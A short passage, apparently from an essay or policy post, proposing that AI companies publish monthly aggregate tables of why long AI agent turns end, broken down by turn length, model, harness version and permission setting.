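The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish stop reasons alongside turn lengths. Anthropic has reported why Claude stops and why people interrupt it, but not separately for short and long turns. So it's unknown whether a typical 45-minute turn ends because the job is done, because Claude has a question or because the user has lost patience. Companies could publish a monthly table of turn counts by length band, stop reason, model, harness version and permission setting, with time spent waiting for the user counted separately. The table would contain only totals,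 so it wouldn't reveal anyone's code or prompts.
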